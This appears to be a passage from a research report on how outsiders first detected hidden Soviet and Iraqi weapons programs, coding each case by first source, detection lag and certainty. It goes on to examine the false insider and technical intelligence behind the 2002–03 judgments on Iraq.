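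American intelligence was right about the source of the anthrax, but partly for the wrong reasons. The CIA believed that soldiers had handled the outbreak almost alone and took this as evidence for its conclusion, but the team found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. Inhaled spores could also explain the long run of deaths without contaminated meat, because they can survive in the lungs for weeks. In one fatal case, symptoms began 43 days after exposure.

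This report dates the first detection of the weapons work at Sverdlovsk to early 1980, about five years after the Biological Weapons Convention made that work illegal. Emigres and local doctors provided the first lead, and technical intelligence supported it. No known insider contributed until later.

### What Pasechnik told the British

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. He defected in late October 1989, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The University of Maryland slides also give October, but Zilinskas gives March. During several months of debriefing, Pasechnik told British officials that Biopreparat was a huge weapons network with a civilian cover, and that its scientists were engineering new pathogens. British officials quietly passed this to Washington.

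American intelligence may have glimpsed Biopreparat before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, although *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) credits him with the first glimpse. In September 1984, Reader's Digest published Anderson and Van Atta's *Poison and Plague Russia's Secret Terror Weapons*, which drew on secret American intelligence and listed eight suspected sites besides Sverdlovsk. The University of Maryland slides list three of them, Omutninsk, Berdsk and Penza, as Biopreparat plants. The article also described a CIA report to President Reagan about a secret gene-splicing program under a General V. I. Ogarkov, and Biopreparat's first director had been Vsevolod Ogarkov.

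Five years before Pasechnik arrived, the CIA had correctly identified several locations, the technology and a name. The article did not reveal who had supplied this information. It also contained serious errors, which readers had no way to distinguish from the accurate information. It put the program under a "Seventh Main Directorate", although the 15th Directorate was by then in charge, and it presented yellow rain as fact, attributing more than 30,000 deaths to Soviet chemical and biological agents.

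Later accounts disagree about how much American intelligence knew. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public 1986 report, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, stated that the United States had monitored the offensive program for decades. A 2010 Carnegie Endowment article argued that the CIA had missed the program, as it had missed Iraq's before the 1991 Gulf War. The declassified record fits neither claim well. Analysts followed Sverdlovsk and a list of suspect plants, but did not understand that a nominally civilian network employed tens of thousands of people. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations understated the problem.

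Pasechnik counts as the first source to reveal Biopreparat, with a lag of 16 years from 1973, because a list of suspected sites is not evidence of what happened inside them. Certainty is medium because the CIA's gene-splicing report might have met the threshold in 1984, which would make the source unknown and the lag 11 years. The surviving record also favors insiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews, including with former Soviet scientists, than from declassified records.

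Analysts had reasons to be cautious about Pasechnik's account. He was a single witness from one institute, and he knew some of the history only second-hand. He had heard from friends about the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov proposed the new program but had never read it. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions, such as how the military meant to use the weapons. Skepticism was also well established. Christopher Davis, who worked in British defense intelligence, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that earlier worries about Soviet compliance had met with "a lot of cold water". The failure of the yellow rain charge gave analysts another reason to want a second source.

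### The protests, the visits and Yeltsin's admission

Britain and the United States did not publicize what Pasechnik had told them. President George Bush did not raise it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a memorandum that admitted part of the program but, in Hoffman's reading, misled him about the rest.

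Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered a proposed reply to the foreign ministry. According to the University of Maryland slides, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told Alibek that he knew "none of what is written here is true". On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

British and American teams first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after long negotiations. Their hosts lied about what the visitors were seeing, but the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. The visits also came late. In November 1986 the Politburo had begun planning to destroy its stockpiles and munitions-filling lines, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. The military removed much of this evidence between 1989 and 1991. The visits helped confirm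 what Pasechnik had said, but the program had already been detected.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. According to the University of Maryland slides, the United States forced his public disclosure. In September, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States that acknowledged the violation. Russia declared the program itself, but under pressure and more than two years after Pasechnik defected.

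Alibek emigrated to the United States later in 1992, also too late to be the first source. He had seen far more of the program than Pasechnik, and Alibek's *Biohazard* claims that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union produced or could produce, though Smithson reports that later visits to Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan, revealed an astonishing capacity. His published account of germ warheads for the SS-18 missile is more doubtful. According to the University of Maryland slides, he did not make the claim in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed.

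The press did not name Pasechnik for years. In January 1993, The Spectator wrote that the British press had never mentioned his name, while an article by Zilinskas dates his public identification to 1994.

### A radar in Siberia and a nerve agent in Moscow

In 1983 American satellites photographed another Soviet secret, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, which made it harder to build one that could guide a defense of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed that it would track satellites. American congressmen visited the site in 1987, and Shevardnadze admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

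An insider revealed the Novichok nerve agents. Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed them, and his duties included checking that foreign intelligence could not detect traces of its work. He published a newspaper article about the chemical weapons program in October 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote that the institute had created a powerful new nerve agent. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov the next month but dropped the case in 1994. The Soviet Union's secret work had not broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature only in 1993.

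| Hidden activity | Start | First detection | First source | Lag | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax weapons work at Sverdlovsk | 1975, when the treaty took effect | Early 1980 | Emigres and doctors without access to the program | About 5 years | Medium |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | Volunteer insider | 16 years | Medium |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | 1983 | Technical intelligence | 3 to 4 years | High |
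| Novichok agents | Early 1970s | 1991 to 1992 | Volunteer insider | About 20 years | Medium |

The Novichok entry is only of medium certainty because Western governments have disclosed little about what they knew before Mirzayanov spoke.

The radar's position and the direction it faced were themselves the violation, and both were visible from above. By contrast, a fermentation plant looks much the same whether it makes vaccines or weapons, and a new nerve agent can begin in an ordinary laboratory, so someone had to explain what those buildings were for. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because Biopreparat was much larger than the radar. One building at Stepnogorsk held ten fermenters, each four stories high.

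The delay in detecting Biopreparat may reflect how long the Soviet state could keep its scientists from leaving or speaking, as much as how well it hid the work. Visibility does not explain why the insiders took so long to come forward. Pasechnik, Mirzayanov and Alibek all did so between 1989 and 1992, as Soviet controls on travel and speech were weakening or had collapsed. Biopreparat had by then employed thousands of people for 16 years without, as far as Smithson records, a single high-level defection.

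## Iraq's nuclear and biological programs, 1991 to 1995

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, and the ceasefire terms required it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Over the next four years, outsiders uncovered two large programs they had mostly missed before the war. An engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 gave the first clear account of how the country was enriching uranium. UN inspectors identified the biological program mainly from purchase records, months before Hussein Kamel, the general often credited with revealing it, defected.

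### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha before the war

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, south of Baghdad. They checked the fuel of two research reactors, one French and one Soviet. Other buildings there housed secret research on enriching uranium for a bomb, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Demetrius Perricos, who inspected Tuwaitha after the war, told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that earlier inspectors had gone "heavily escorted" to only two or three facilities.

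Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq in 1991, partly defended the IAEA in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). They noted that the agency could demand a special inspection to look beyond declared material, but it had never done so, and no treaty member had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so they would probably have rejected a tip.

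Inspectors also missed cheating at the reactors they did visit. Iraq secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium from uranium it had put into a model fuel bundle meant only for display. A bomb needs kilograms, but Iraq had evaded the part of the inspection system that was supposed to work best.

### An enrichment method that analysts had written off

Iraqi officials told inspectors that Iraq had turned to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha, in 1981. In 1982 Iraq began exploring electromagnetic isotope separation, alongside centrifuges and other methods. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238.

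The electromagnetic method uses a calutron, a machine that gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them in a beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms slightly more tightly than those of heavier ones, so a collector in the right place catches mostly uranium-235. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the path is proportional to the square root of the mass, and the square root of 238/235 is about 1.006. In Iraq's larger machines the radius was about one meter, so the paths of uranium-235 and uranium-238 differed in radius by only about 6 millimeters.

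Albright and Hibbs (1991) explained in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* that about 90 percent of the uranium fed into a calutron misses the collectors and sticks to the inside of the machine, so workers have to stop it every few weeks, take it apart and scrub it with acid. The United States ran more than 1,100 calutrons during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then abandoned the method for weapons and declassified much of the technology.

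American analysts therefore assumed that Iraq would not bother with calutrons and looked for centrifuges instead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. In 1982 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had warned that calutrons might attract a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labor force. Its list of 20 countries that had researched calutrons did not include Iraq.

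Iraq had the money and the electricity, since much of its hydroelectric capacity was idle. Its engineers also improved on the wartime design. Davis and Kay reported that computerized controls and quicker maintenance would let the machines run more than half the time, which outside experts had not accounted for.

The purchases were hard to spot because any research laboratory could buy the components. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings and machined them at home, so the foundry never saw their final shape. The United States did not specifically control exports of calutron parts. In 1989 US Customs seized 27 large vacuum pumps on their way to Iraq. Experts guessed at the time that the pumps might be for enrichment, but calutrons emerged as the likely use only after the war. The seizure did not reveal a site or an enrichment method, so it does not count as a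 first detection.

One outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, says he did identify the method. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), he wrote that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use calutrons, three years before the Iraqis say they started work on them. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, so his claim is hard to test and does not change the count.

### From the hostages to the seized documents

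The earliest clue may have come from Westerners whom Iraq took hostage after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq held some of them near nuclear sites and released them in December. One official told Albright and Hibbs that particles removed from these hostages gave evidence of calutron activity. Calutrons leave behind uranium with extremely little uranium-235, which helps identify their use, but American officials would not say whether the particles contained such uranium. They did not treat the evidence as conclusive until more direct information arrived.

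The bombing campaign also suggests that the clue had little effect. American planners thought that Tarmiya, the main calutron plant, might make centrifuges or missiles. Early in the war, a plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the plant was important, though they still did not know what it did, and destroyed both it and an identical complex at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq.

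The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991, with support from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up to disarm Iraq. Iraqi staff helped inspectors find most of the uranium already under safeguards (IAEA, 1992). But at Tuwaitha, Iraqis had been removing equipment and bulldozing rubble into buildings to hide what they had contained. At Tarmiya, the team ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but one building the size of a football field had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, which suggested calutrons.

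During that visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and told American authorities about the calutron program. He had trained abroad and returned in May 1990 to try to get his family out, but the government forced him to work in the nuclear program. He knew many of the sites. Inspectors later confirmed that Iraq had done pilot work at Tuwaitha and planned to use Tarmiya for large-scale production.

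Other claims attributed to the engineer were much less reliable. According to press reports, he said that Iraq had already made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Officials familiar with his testimony doubted this, and one compared him to an assembly-line worker who installs a single component but claims to know the car's top speed. In July 1991 inspectors put the maximum at 3 kilograms. Iraq later declared that Tarmiya had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 percent, far too little for a bomb. Like Pasechnik, the engineer was reliable about the work he had seen but not about the program as a whole.

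Overhead images helped inspectors find the equipment. In May and early June, observers saw the Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects that looked like parts of magnets. On 23 June inspectors reached a military site at Abu Gharaib where some of this equipment was supposed to be. Guards kept them out for three days, and the site was empty when they got in.

The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that photo interpreters then traced the equipment to a compound near Fallujah. Inspectors arrived on 28 June without warning. Guards again refused to let them search but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw a long convoy leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound, caught up with the trucks and photographed the calutron parts while Iraqi security men fired shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programs but insisted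 they were civilian.

Proof of a weapons program came from documents. On 23 and 24 September, inspectors raided two sites in Baghdad and found designs for an implosion bomb, along with the program's personnel and purchasing records. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days before agreeing to let it keep copies. Inspectors eventually took about 70,000 pages to Vienna, and Iraq admitted that it had been working on a bomb.

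This report therefore counts the nuclear program, with medium certainty, as first detected by a volunteer insider in 1991, a lag of nine years from 1982. If the particles from the hostages really identified calutrons, technical intelligence came first, in December 1990, with a lag of eight years. However, that version depends on one unnamed official and is hard to reconcile with how little American planners understood about Tarmiya a month later.

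The engineer's testimony may also have saved inspectors only weeks or months. Davis and Kay wrote that it made the puzzle "much easier" to solve, but inspectors had already entered Tarmiya, which had an enormous power supply. Davis and Kay estimated that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The first of them known to have told a foreign government about the calutrons was a reluctant recent recruit, who did so only after Iraq had lost a war and admitted inspectors.

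### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq was more strongly suspected of having a biological program than a nuclear one at the outset, but the evidence was weaker. During the war, coalition forces had taken extensive precautions against anthrax and botulinum toxin. In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons, and it later admitted only to a small research program with ten staff. UNSCOM had no defector to contradict this, and, as in the Soviet Union, the outside of a building did not show what its fermenters were growing.

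Inspectors made progress by tallying Iraq's supplies. In autumn 1994, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried to account for all the relevant equipment and growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories raise bacteria, that Iraq had acquired. Hospitals use growth medium to diagnose infections, but a weapons plant needs it in bulk. In December UNSCOM asked several governments for sales records. The news agency JTA, citing intelligence experts, reported that Israel supplied documents on 10 tons of growth medium that Oxoid, a British company, had sold to Iraq.

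UNSCOM set out its calculation in a report to the Security Council in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995). Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth media a year, but in 1988 alone a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms, supposedly for hospitals. That amount would have lasted almost two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, in which time hospitals would have used at most one tonne.

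The packaging and the type of medium were also wrong for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy packages of up to a kilogram, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types and had left out those that hospitals used most. The types it chose were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

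Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had also made no attempt to resupply the looted hospitals, although it still had tonnes of usable medium. It first produced documents to support the story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

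Iraq called the import a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry also kept buying its usual small packages. The ministry ordered a few kilograms of two types of medium just months after the purchasing agency had imported more than two tonnes of them.

Other purchases supported the same conclusion. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles small enough to spread through the air, and a supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suited to weapons. Inspectors also suspected Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed. The design of its animal house included expensive air filters, which made little sense unless the animals were for experiments with infectious agents. Iraq had also given a false destination for a fermenter that went to the plant.

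The evidence of a weapon was indirect. UNSCOM had inferred a weapons program by ruling out the legitimate uses, and in April it reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological agents. The finding still meets the coding rule, because it was correct and it identified a material, a quantity and a probable plant, all of which other people could check. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, the finding also helped persuade two Security Council members, both of which wanted to lift trade sanctions, that Iraq was hiding something major.

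On 1 July 1995, Iraqi officials admitted to an offensive biological program that had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied having put any into weapons. This partial admission fits the problem that *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes. Continued denial would keep the sanctions in place, but each new admission also made the Security Council less likely to lift them.

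In the count, the first source is inspection, aided by suppliers' records from other governments. A company that hands over invoices for hospital supplies isn't an insider source unless someone there knowingly reveals the weapons program. The date is late 1994 to April 1995, about ten years after the defense ministry approved the program in 1985. Counting from an earlier attempt in the 1970s would double the lag, but Iraq told inspectors that this work had achieved little and ended in 1978. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, noted that Iraq ratified the Biological Weapons Convention only in June 1991. The lag is about four years if measured from April 1991, when the ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to declare the program.

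This conclusion also has medium certainty. During the war, the coalition took precautions against the two agents that Iraq mainly produced, so some government may have had specific evidence in 1990 that it has never explained.

### What Hussein Kamel added

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had for years run the agencies that built Iraq's secret weapons. He left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and received asylum in Jordan. Inspectors had reported their findings on the biological program four months earlier, and Iraq had admitted to producing biological agents five weeks before he left, although people often credit him with revealing the program.

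Kamel's departure produced much new information, most of it from the Iraqi government. On 13 August a minister wrote to Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, inviting him to Baghdad and blaming Kamel for hiding information. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted less than two weeks before and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August officials sent Ekeus to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house he found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, as well as videotapes, computer disks and weapons parts.

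Ekeus first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, after these events. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), a record of the conversation, shows that Ekeus himself supplied many of the facts about biological weapons. For example, he asked whether there had been 25 missile warheads, and Kamel agreed. Kamel dismissed as a joke the claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm. He may have told other governments more before Ekeus arrived.

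UNSCOM described the new disclosures in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 11 October 1995. The last row of the table comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The biological details in the right-hand column are Iraq's statements, which UNSCOM had not yet verified.

| Subject | Established or admitted before 7 August 1995 | Known only afterwards |
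|---|---|---|
| Biological program | Offensive, with Al Hakam as its main plant | Further production sites, and an earlier attempt in the 1970s |
| Agents | Two, in large quantities | Several others, including aflatoxin, ricin and a wheat disease |
| Quantities | 17 tonnes of growth medium missing | At least 19,000 liters of botulinum toxin and 8,500 liters of anthrax |
| Biological weapons | Inspectors suspected them; Iraq denied them | 166 filled bombs and 25 filled missile warheads |
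| VX, a nerve agent | Laboratory work in 1987 and 1988 | Industrial production, in a program that ran from 1985 to 1990 |
| Nuclear program | Enrichment and bomb design | A crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards |

Kamel's account was not entirely reliable. He told Ekeus that the VX program had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, but UNSCOM concluded from the documents that it had continued until December 1990. He also denied the crash nuclear effort, which the Iraqi government had by then admitted. But he was right that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons. That statement received too little attention in 2002 and 2003, when other insiders described weapons that did not exist.

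Inspectors also deserve only part of the credit, because they saw through Iraq's biological declaration but accepted much of a false chemical one. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June, UNSCOM was "confident" that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's past chemical weapons. Within three months it learned that it had badly underestimated the VX program. In a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years.

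Kamel's defection probably did more than any inspection to expose the scale of the programs, although they had already been detected. It had this effect largely because Iraq's leaders expected him to talk and tried to give their own version first. An insider can therefore push a government to disclose information without supplying it himself. This effect would be weaker against a government that did not need the Security Council to lift sanctions.

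### Wider access for nuclear inspectors

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that policymakers strengthened the inspection system because Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections. The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as buildings next to nuclear ones, and lets inspectors visit suspect sites with much less political difficulty than in a special inspection. The IAEA now also uses tips from national intelligence agencies.

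Those rules would have helped at Tuwaitha, where the secret laboratories stood near reactors that inspectors already visited, but much less at Tarmiya, a site 45 kilometers north of Baghdad with no declared nuclear work. Someone would still have had to tell the IAEA to look there. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems, including this one, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

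Inspectors also gained early practice in Iraq with environmental sampling, which later proved important in Iran. A United Nations report on the October 1991 inspection described samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha that regularly contained uranium enriched to 93 percent. Its isotopes differed from those of the uranium that France had supplied. This was puzzling because, by Davis and Kay's account, Iraq had enriched less than a gram of uranium above 10 percent. Sampling could show that a material was present, but inspectors still had to work out where it came from. By 1995 the IAEA was sampling rivers from the Turkish border to Basra, and UNSCOM helicopters carried its experts between sites.

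The accounting that exposed the biological program led to no comparable reform. UNSCOM could demand hospital purchasing records and search almost any building because Iraq had lost a war and wanted sanctions lifted, but no one has those powers under the Biological Weapons Convention.

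## Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when insiders described weapons that did not exist

American and British intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 war, and that mistake influenced their judgments for the next decade. In October 2002 the American agencies wrongly concluded in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons soon after the 1991 war and had not tried to revive its nuclear program. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a US presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, traces much of the false evidence to people who claimed inside knowledge.

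### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The judgment about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. His real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, according to Fandom's *Rafid Ahmed Alwan*, and he left Iraq in 1999. He sought asylum in Germany, where the foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

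Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants to evade inspectors. He said he was present at a 1998 production run when an accident killed 12 workers. By March 2002 British analysts had recorded seven plants from his account, six on the road and one on rails. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review, quotes an earlier British assessment that one site had reportedly made 20 to 30 tonnes of biological product in four months.

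The DIA did not try to check whether Curveball was reliable. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job, a view that the Senate intelligence committee had called a "serious lapse" in 2004. The Germans refused to let the Americans interview him, partly because, they said, he spoke no English. In May 2000, however, an American official met him to look for medical signs of exposure to a biological agent. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

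More serious doubts came in April 2002, when another foreign service warned the CIA that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service that handled Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative called Curveball "crazy", worried that he was a fabricator, and said the service would publicly deny all this to avoid embarrassment.

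CIA officers argued about the source known as Curveball on 19 December 2002. An operations officer said that nobody had vetted him, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst prevailed. A memorandum the next day played down the doubts and stated that American contractors had replicated his design and that "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had probably never got beyond drawings.

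Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days removing doubtful material from his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, but the claim about mobile laboratories stayed in. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director about Curveball, and also warned its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. The deputy director did not remember being warned, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell.

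After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the program began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and asked about a wall, visible in satellite images, that blocked the route he had described for the trailers. He could not explain it, and in May the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

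The Germans blamed the Americans. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz, writing for the Los Angeles Times, that Curveball had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the story of the accident, and the BND had a reputation to protect. But some details changed as they passed between agencies. Britain's MI6 discovered after the war that the reports it received had left out or garbled an important technical point. The plants Curveball described would have made a wet slurry, which keeps for less time than dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Even if true, his account would not have supported the British judgment that Iraq held recently made stocks.

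### The exile group's defectors

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, supplied two of the defectors whose claims appeared in the October 2002 estimate. One described mobile laboratories and the other a possible new nuclear facility. The CIA later judged both to be fabricators.

The DIA had already issued a notice in May 2002 that the first source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it went into both the estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew of the notice attended the meetings where Powell's staff checked the speech, but did not realize that the passage came from this source.

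| Source for mobile laboratories in the October 2002 estimate | Reports | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA withdrew them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He retracted his account in October 2003, but the DIA never withdrew the report |
| The INC's defector | 1 | The DIA labeled him a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate |
| A fourth source | 1 | The commission called the source problematic but kept the details classified |

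Accounts differ on how much the INC mattered. A senator's statement in the Congressional Record (2006) describes the intelligence committee's finding that the group had tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors. Five Republican members dissented, and according to the news report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, they argued that such information had played little role in the agencies' judgments. The Robb-Silberman commission also called the effect on the estimate "negligible", and found no sign that the INC had coached Curveball, whose false story was the most influential.

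Britain did not rely on the INC's defector, but its human sources were little better. The Butler review examined MI6's five main sources on Iraq, besides Curveball. After the war, MI6 withdrew the reports of one source and had serious doubts about a new sub-source who had supplied information to another. A third was authoritative on some subjects but had only repeated what his contacts said about chemical and biological weapons. MI6 still considered the other two reliable, and their reports had been less alarming than the rest.

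### The insiders who said the weapons were gone

Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs, gave the most important accurate account seven years before the estimate. He told UN inspectors in August 1995 that he had ordered Iraq's chemical weapons destroyed and that the biological weapons and missiles had been destroyed too. The Iraq Survey Group largely confirmed this. It found that Saddam Hussein had told Kamel to destroy the biological stocks in secret because the 1991 inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. Iraq also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that summer, but kept documents, some equipment and the Al Hakam plant.

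Kamel's defection, however, made American analysts more suspicious of what Iraq might still be hiding, because the disclosures that followed, especially about the nerve agent VX, showed that it had hidden more than they had thought. There were also reasons to doubt Kamel, since some of his other statements were wrong and Iraq had no records that could prove what it had secretly destroyed. Still, his claim was stronger evidence than an official denial from Baghdad, because he had left the country and was admitting to weapons he had helped build and hide.

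In 2006, Tyler Drumheller, a former CIA division chief, said on television that Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, had told the agency through an intermediary in 2002 that Iraq had no active weapons programs. The same year, the journalist James Risen reported in his book *State of War* that the CIA had asked some 30 relatives of Iraqi scientists to question the scientists, and that all the relatives said the programs had ended.

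Official findings support the substance of these denials. The Iraq Survey Group interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, and all denied having done such work since 1990. The record of what Sabri said is less clear. The Robb-Silberman commission described a September 2002 report that a senior Iraqi official, whom it did not name, had said Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. When CIA officers interviewed this official after the war, he denied saying this. If the official was Sabri, the CIA received two opposite accounts of his views.

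A foreign minister would probably have denied that Iraq had weapons even if it had them, so his denial alone was weak evidence. The scientists' private answers to their relatives deserved more weight, although fear might have kept the scientists quiet too. The commission thought doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had reached one of the few advisers who knew of Saddam's decisions.

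### The aluminum tubes and the tanker trucks

Technical evidence was just as misleading. From the late 1990s Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and in June 2001 authorities seized part of a shipment in Jordan. The CIA and the DIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors in uranium enrichment centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy, who knew enrichment technology well, thought the tubes were better suited to conventional rockets, according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013).

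The Energy Department was right. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US military's experts on conventional weapons, who did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. In September 2002, the CIA rejected a suggestion from one of its officers to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because the agency had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

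British analysts were more cautious. They knew that to use the tubes as rotors, Iraq would have to shorten them and shave metal off the inside and outside, which made little sense when it had demanded such precise tolerances. But the British government left this out of its public dossier. The Iraq Survey Group later explained that the rockets were inaccurate, and that engineers under pressure for quick results had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving accuracy. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports the Senate committee's conclusion that the information available before the war pointed to rockets.

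The case that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks at about 11 ammunition depots and other sites. Iraq had used this type of truck around chemical weapons in the 1980s, supposedly for decontamination, so analysts took the trucks as a sign that chemical weapons were present. They then reasoned that if so many sites had the weapons, Iraq must already have issued them to its forces, and must therefore have resumed production within the past year. Each step depended on the one before, and the first was wrong. The trucks could equally have been used to carry water or fight fires. When imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious sites after the war, they saw only ordinary maintenance and supply work.

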